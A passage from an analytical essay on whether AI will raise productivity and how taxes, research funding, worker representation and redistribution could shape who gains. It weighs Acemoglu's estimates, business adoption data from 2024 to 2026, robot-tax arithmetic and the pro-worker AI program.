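Acemoglu assumes that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Neil Thompson and others. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He then averages the 40% saving from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from the call center study to get 27% of labor costs. Labor is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu treats this as an upper figure because both studies covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder ones lowers it to about 0.53%.

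Waters replies that the consulting firm McKinsey estimates AI could reach 60% of existing work and raise productivity by up to 3.4% a year. The table shows how Acemoglu's upper figure changes if the exposed share triples, and then if more of the exposed tasks also become profitable.

| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth doing with AI | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
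| 20% (Acemoglu) | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 23% | 14.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 50% | 14.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 100% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% |

Tripling the share only triples the gain, to 2%, while growth of 3.4% a year would compound to about 40% over the decade, so the share cannot explain most of the disagreement. Part of the disagreement arises because McKinsey's top figure is for labor productivity and includes other automation technologies as well as generative AI.

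The 23% and the 27% now look like the most doubtful inputs. Both describe tools from 2024 or earlier, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The formula also leaves out new products and new tasks, which Waters calls a bonus and which Rotman and Acemoglu consider the main source of broad prosperity. The 0.6% is best read as a forecast of what we get if companies keep using AI to do existing work somewhat more cheaply. That makes it useful to Rotman's argument, but it isn't an upper limit on what AI can do.

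### The case for patience

Optimists say the gains have been small so far because businesses need time to adapt to new technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson studied it in the early 1990s and came to the same conclusion about computers as the optimists do now about AI. US productivity growth then picked up in the middle of the decade.

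Brynjolfsson now expects AI to follow a "J-curve," in which a major technology first slows measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a company moves 10 of its 100 employees from customers' work to cleaning up its data and redesigning its procedures. It sells about 10% less for the same hours, so its measured productivity falls 10%. That understates the company's progress, because the new procedures are a valuable asset that the statistics mostly don't count as output. When the ten return to their old work and the procedures let everybody produce 20% more than at the start, measured productivity jumps by a third, from 90% to 120% of its original level. That overstates the progress in this stage, because part of the jump comes from the ten returning to their old work.

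Rotman replies that the record of information technology is a weak argument for waiting. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but it has been what he calls "relatively dismal" since the mid-2000s, despite smartphones, social media and apps like Uber.

This goes too far. The figures in his own 2016 essay show a strong boost that lasted about ten years. A decade of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.3% leaves output per hour about 16% higher, many times what Acemoglu expects from AI. The history shows that the gains from a technology can run out, and that later products of the same industry may add little. That is a good reason not to count on a permanent boom, but it doesn't refute the J-curve. The J-curve's weakness is instead that a technology in its early stage looks much the same in the statistics as one that will never raise productivity.

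Waters cited an MIT study as finding that 95% of generative AI projects produce zero return, a statistic Rotman thought was "telling." It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, and is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 business leaders. They reported that about 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable effect on productivity or profit. The other 95% includes organizations that never tried such a tool. About one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded, which is not obviously bad for a new technology.

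A larger survey supports a milder version of the claim. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. This fits the patience argument at least as well as Rotman's, since a tool that people barely use can't do much for productivity, however well designed it is. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, more than twice what Acemoglu allows for over ten years, but executives' forecasts about new technology are not very reliable.

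### Productivity and business use in late 2026

US productivity growth has improved since Rotman's 2016 essay. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over a full year, a less noisy measure, was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 1.3% of 2005 to 2015 but below the 2.8% of the decade before.

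AI probably accounts for only part of this. Waters notes that growth had already passed 2% in 2024, when few businesses used AI, and Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) describes consistent growth since the pandemic. Spending on data centers and equipment can also raise output per hour without raising TFP. But Acemoglu's estimate is very low. Productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points a year faster than it was from 2005 to 2015, and if AI supplied even a tenth of that improvement by raising TFP, its contribution would exceed the 0.07 points in his upper figure.

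Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the same quarter. Rotman would predict this, but one quarter is weak evidence, and Mandel was already describing slow growth in physical industries years before generative AI.

Business use of AI has spread quickly. In February 2024, 5.4% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By November 1, 2026, the figure in Kent Applied's table was 25.0%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the bureau changed the question. The programmer Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the survey first asked about AI in "producing goods or services," and from November 2025 about AI in any business function. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to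 be called AI.

Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the original question. Under the broader question, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than a year. Use roughly doubled between early 2024 and late 2025, then grew by about another two fifths. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026, but its data comes from the corporate card company Ramp, whose customers are not a random sample.

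Large companies are also more likely than small ones to use AI. In Willison's averages, about 41% of companies with 250 or more employees use it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Small companies have less money and fewer specialists to adapt a general model to their work, so they depend more on someone else building the right product. Rotman's worry about neglect seems well founded here.

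### Science

Rotman's 2024 essay also advised patience about AI's contribution to science, but in some fields that advice is already out of date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof that month of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimization problems. In physics, Chandra and colleagues report in "TheoPhysEval" (October 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, for an average of under $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day.

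These results matter for the economic argument because Acemoglu's formula counts only savings on existing tasks, and discoveries can create new products. But mathematics and theoretical physics are unusual because researchers can check an answer without building anything. Someone still has to make a new battery, charge it hundreds of times and work out how to manufacture it cheaply, and a new drug needs trials in patients. Rotman's patience was misplaced for the theoretical work but still seems right for the economic gains, which will depend on how fast laboratories, hospitals and factories can test new ideas and put them to use.

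## What governments and companies could change: taxes, research funding and the design of work

Rotman's fourth premise, that policy and company decisions can change the outcome, is easiest to test on taxes, because governments already tax workers and machines at different rates. In the Turing Trap essay, which Rotman covered in April 2022, Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion of profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first owes payroll tax and has workers who pay income tax, so the government collects much less from the second. Brynjolfsson wants to end this imbalance, and he also sees a case for favoring wages outright, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low earners.

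Rotman had given his view three years earlier in MIT Technology Review's *Should we tax robots?* (June 2019), a short account of a debate at one of the magazine's conferences. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, argued that a government that taxes labor and lets companies deduct the cost of machines is subsidizing robots. Ryan Avent of *The Economist* replied that a robot tax would do little to help with automation and that the threat to jobs was overblown. About 70% of the audience sided with Avent, although both speakers wanted to shift taxes from labor to capital, as Somers noted in an account for MIT's business school. Rotman conceded that taxing robots would not solve the problem of lost jobs, but he wrote, "We should at least remove tax incentives that favor robots over people." So he supports equal tax treatment of robots and people, and is sympathetic to a robot tax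 without quite calling for one.

### How a tax can make a worse machine pay

Acemoglu (2021) reports that US labor has been taxed at an effective rate of more than 25% over four decades, through payroll and federal income taxes, while equipment and software were taxed at about 15% around 2000. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the rate on equipment was about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

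Suppose a worker needs to take home $40,000 a year. With a 25% tax, the employer has to pay $40,000 ÷ 0.75, or $53,333. A machine that does the same work costs *m* a year before tax and *m* ÷ (1 − *t*) after it, where *t* is the tax rate on equipment. The employer saves money by replacing the worker whenever the machine's after-tax cost is less than $53,333.

| Tax rate on equipment | Highest pre-tax cost at which the machine still pays | Excess over the worker's $40,000 |
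|---|---|---|
| 25% (same as labor) | $40,000 | 0% |
| 15% | $45,333 | 13% |
| 5% | $50,667 | 27% |
| 0% | $53,333 | 33% |

At a 5% rate, a company can profit from a machine that uses up to 27% more resources than the person it replaces. Nothing about the machine is better. (I have simplified by applying each rate to the whole yearly cost. Taxes on equipment really fall on the return it earns, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative.)

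The 2025 US tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, strengthened this incentive by permanently letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Under the previous law, the first-year deduction had shrunk to 40% and would have disappeared in 2027. With a federal corporate tax of 21%, a company that buys a $100,000 machine now saves $21,000 in tax immediately, so the machine costs it $79,000 after tax. The government later takes 21% of what the machine earns. The company has paid 79% of the price and keeps 79% of the income, so it earns the same rate of return as it would with no corporate tax. If it borrows the money and can deduct the interest as well, the tax system subsidizes the purchase.

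This matters less for AI than it may seem, because most businesses rent AI rather than buy it. A company that pays a monthly fee for a customer-service agent can deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages, and could already do so before 2025. The new rule mainly makes data centers cheaper for their owners, who may or may not pass on the saving. For a company choosing between hiring a person and subscribing to AI, most of the remaining imbalance comes from taxes on the person's pay. Cutting those taxes would address the imbalance more directly than making companies deduct equipment slowly.

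The evidence is also mixed on whether making equipment cheaper reduces employment. Using a model of the US economy, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. But "Capital Investment and Labor Demand" (2021), by Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, used census records to study what happened when earlier versions of the write-off made equipment cheaper for US factories. Investment and employment rose, but wages and productivity did not. Lower costs let the factories expand, and they needed workers to run the new machines.

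This is good evidence that not every tax break for machines destroys jobs. It is weaker evidence about AI, since an AI agent that handles a task alone needs no operator. On balance, the case for equal taxation rests more on avoiding waste than on any large, proven gain in employment.

A special tax on robots would probably have to be small. The MIT economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found that the best rate was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to TechHQ's *Robot tax*. A tax of $1,000 to $3,700 on a $100,000 robot would save few jobs that automation seriously threatened. AI is harder to tax than a robot arm because companies can easily sell AI services across borders, according to Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits*.

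### Public money for research and industry

Rotman is much more enthusiastic about public investment. In "2022's seismic shift in US tech policy will change how we innovate," his introduction to MIT Technology Review's 2023 list of breakthrough technologies, he welcomes the return of industrial policy, in which a government supports particular industries and technologies. Three laws had promised $550 billion in new spending on infrastructure, $280 billion on semiconductors and science, and $390 billion on clean energy and related measures. MIT Technology Review Japan published a translation of the essay in 2024 as *バイデン政権のテック政策 残されたイノベーションの芽*.

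Rotman answers the common complaint that governments are bad at picking winners by pointing to two federal loans from the same period. Solyndra, a solar panel maker, borrowed more than $500 million and went bankrupt, but Tesla also got a loan. He accepts that industrial policy requires choices, but doubts that the three laws added up to a coherent set of choices. *Munk Prof. Dan Breznitz in MIT Technology Review* (Wang, 2023) excerpts the original English, in which Rotman reports advice from Breznitz, an innovation scholar in Toronto, that cities stop imitating Silicon Valley and help local companies make better and cheaper products.

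The most useful criticism in the essay comes from the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, who told Rotman that semiconductor factories are a poor way to create good jobs because they are highly automated. Rodrik would spend the money on raising productivity in services, where most Americans work. For example, the growing number of elder-care workers could do more skilled work if they had digital tools designed for it. Rotman later made similar calls for AI that helps nurses and teachers.

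Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) offer a reason to use public money for this. They argue that markets choose badly between competing approaches to a technology because success attracts more investment. Once automation is ahead, researchers train in it, suppliers build for it and investors understand it, so the next dollar earns more there even if another approach would eventually have been better for society. A government can offset that advantage by paying for what the neglected approach lacks. For AI in elder care, this might mean a shared set of carefully anonymized records, trials in several nursing homes, and a promise to buy a tool that meets a stated standard. It could also pay for the pooled factory data that no single manufacturer will supply.

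Rotman's "How to measure the returns on R&D spending" (MIT Technology Review, 2025) argues more generally that research is worth funding because it pays. Mireles (2025), in *A Good Idea to Cut Public Funding for R&D?*, recommends the article as an account of recent work on public returns but adds that it leaves many questions open. A 2020 paper by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers shows why economists expect the returns to be high. Suppose a country spends 2.7% of its GDP on research and development, and this spending produces all of its 1.8% annual growth in output per person. One year's research then raises output by 1.8% in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, those gains are worth 1.8% ÷ 0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP, which is about $13 for every dollar spent. Even after allowing for long delays and the other investment that growth requires, Jones and Summers found it difficult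 to get the return below $4.

That calculation covers private and public research together. For public research alone, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) compared changes in US government research budgets with later productivity, and credited government-funded research with about a quarter of the growth in business TFP since the Second World War. Both results support spending more on research, but because they are averages over everything from vaccines to radar, they don't show that officials can raise the return, or spread it more widely, by favoring AI that helps workers.

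Since Rotman wrote about industrial policy, the US has moved away from most of what he wanted. He had worried that the semiconductor law only authorized research money, so Congress still had to provide it every year, and mostly it did not. The law authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for 2024, but the agency got about $9.1 billion.

The Trump administration then asked for cuts of roughly 40% to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 56% to the NSF for 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The center also cites an estimate that the government canceled NIH grants worth $8.5 billion, of which more than $3.3 billion remained unspent. Congress refused most of the NSF cut and gave the agency about 3% less than the year before. But according to the Kent Clark Center's *Funding (or Not Funding) Science*, the administration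 sought another large cut in 2026, of 55%, and the NSF was slow to hand out the money it had. MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, has pointed out that China now funds more research and development than the US, for the first time.

The NSF's internal priorities changed too. Its directorate for turning research into products was set to get 33% more than in 2025, while its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences was set to get 30% less. The increase could help Rotman's program, which needs working products as well as discoveries. The cut is harder to reconcile with it, since psychologists and economists do much of the research on whether a tool helps the people who use it.

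In August 2025, the US government converted semiconductor subsidies it had promised to Intel into a 10% stake in the company, becoming its largest shareholder. AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025) objects that the grants were meant to encourage private investment while leaving competition intact. The stake gives the public a claim on future profits, a little like the wider ownership Rotman recommended in 2015, though it was not designed to help workers. Rotman's 2023 essay opens with President Biden at the groundbreaking for Intel's new site in Ohio. According to American Affairs, the site had not made any chips after nearly four years, which the magazine blames more on Intel's own troubles than on the policy.

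### Competition, public computing and worker voice

Rotman relies mostly on Coyle to raise the danger of concentration. Competition policy is the obvious response, and it could limit how much of the money a few companies keep. In September 2025, for example, a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. The order may help rival AI companies, but it gives them no new reason to build something for a nursing home. In his 2021 essay, Acemoglu argues that competition also matters for the direction of research, because companies explore fewer approaches when a handful of them dominate a field. That is plausible, though more competitors don't guarantee more variety.

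Public computing would let universities explore approaches that companies ignore. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource to give researchers access to computers and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much about every 31 hours in 2026. A public program of that size can't compete to build the most advanced models, but it could pay for many projects that each adapt an open-weight model to one kind of work. Such adaptation costs less than building the models and is probably more neglected.

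Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford built Tutor CoPilot (2024), which suggests how a human tutor could respond to a struggling child during an online lesson. They tested it with 900 tutors and 1,800 students from underserved communities. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. It is very close to what Rotman asks for, and the results are evidence that people know how to build such tools. The trial didn't measure what happened to the tutors' pay, or whether a school with better tutors would hire more or fewer of them.

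Workers can also influence how companies use AI. One of the clearest examples is the contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. It allowed writers to use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not require them to use it or count AI's output as a writer's work in order to pay the writer less. The writers had a strong union and skills that the studios needed, while most call-center agents have neither.

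Formal representation on its own may do less. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, in "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), studied a German reform that ended the requirement for some new companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Critics had feared that worker representatives would scare off investment, but companies that still had the requirement invested at least as much as those without it. They didn't pay higher wages or give workers a larger share of the income, perhaps because a minority of seats is too few to change much.

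### The pro-worker program

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson put several of these ideas into a program in 2023. They proposed equal taxes on employing people and owning equipment or algorithms, more public funding for technology that complements workers, and limits on the surveillance of employees. They also proposed a center of AI expertise inside the government to advise public schools and health programs on whether a tool sold as helping staff actually helps them. Their "Building pro-worker artificial intelligence," from February 2026, defines "pro-worker" AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable, which is a stricter test than whether a person still has some part in the work.

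The program overlaps with Rotman's position on taxes and research. Its advice to public buyers adds a financial incentive for developers, which Rotman's appeals to them lack. Governments pay for much of education and health care, so they can insist on evidence that a product makes teachers or nurses better at their jobs before they buy it. A company may comply to win the contract even if it doesn't care about those workers.

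Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, attacks the whole idea because he doubts that an official could judge that evidence. He argues that nobody can tell in advance which inventions will help workers and which will replace them, so a government that tries to choose will often choose wrongly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who used the example of taxi maps, reach a similar conclusion and recommend judging AI by its outcomes rather than by whether it automates a task.

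I think Smith is right about inventions but much less right about policies. Equal taxes don't require predictions. They stop the government from favoring machines and leave the choice to employers. A school district can also test a tutoring tool for a year, then decide whether to keep it, without predicting what the tool will do. The objection is strongest against research funding, where officials have to choose years before they see a product. They can spread the money over many projects and expect most to fail, as Rotman's comparison of Solyndra and Tesla implies. But while it's easy to see whether a car company is selling cars, it takes years to learn whether a technology raised nurses' wages, and by then the funding has usually gone elsewhere.

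### Sharing the gains afterward

If governments can't steer AI reliably, they could let companies build whatever is most profitable and then redistribute the money. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, wants to tax data use and AI companies' unusually high profits and pay everyone a regular dividend, the university's Ford School reports. The model is Alaska, which pays residents a yearly share of its oil wealth, $1,000 each in 2025. Paying the same to about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. That is a lot of tax to raise from a few companies, and each payment would still replace very little of a lost salary.

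Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of residents with jobs, though more of them worked part-time. This eases the common worry that people who receive such payments will stop working. A payment large enough to live on might have a different effect, but in an economy that needed few workers, it would matter less if some people stopped working.

Redistribution's great advantage is that it works whatever AI turns out to do, but it has three problems that steering would partly avoid. One is that people may want more than income from a job. According to a reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review, a lot depends on whether people need paid work for a sense of purpose, but either way, anyone who takes automation seriously should consider more policies than Acemoglu does.

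Another problem is that national taxes don't redistribute income across borders. An American dividend would not help a call-center agent in Manila who lost a job to American software. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, warn that AI could increase poverty around the world while rewarding the countries that lead in the technology.

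The third is timing. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues that governments might lack the will to redistribute on a large scale until labor markets had collapsed, when the people who needed the money would have little power to demand it. The article instead proposes "predistribution," or spreading skills and ownership of capital widely before the disruption. This applies Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power to welfare policy, and it returns to Rotman's 2015 position. Rotman had already written in the 2019 article on robot taxes that if we don't tax the robots, we will have to think seriously about who owns them.

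Acemoglu (2026) was still asking for a change of direction in July 2026, in the Atlantic essay *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*. The interventions with measured results so far are small or indirect, such as a tutoring tool, a German board rule and an oil dividend. The largest relevant change in US policy, the 2025 write-off for equipment, makes machines cheaper but leaves taxes on hiring people mostly unchanged.
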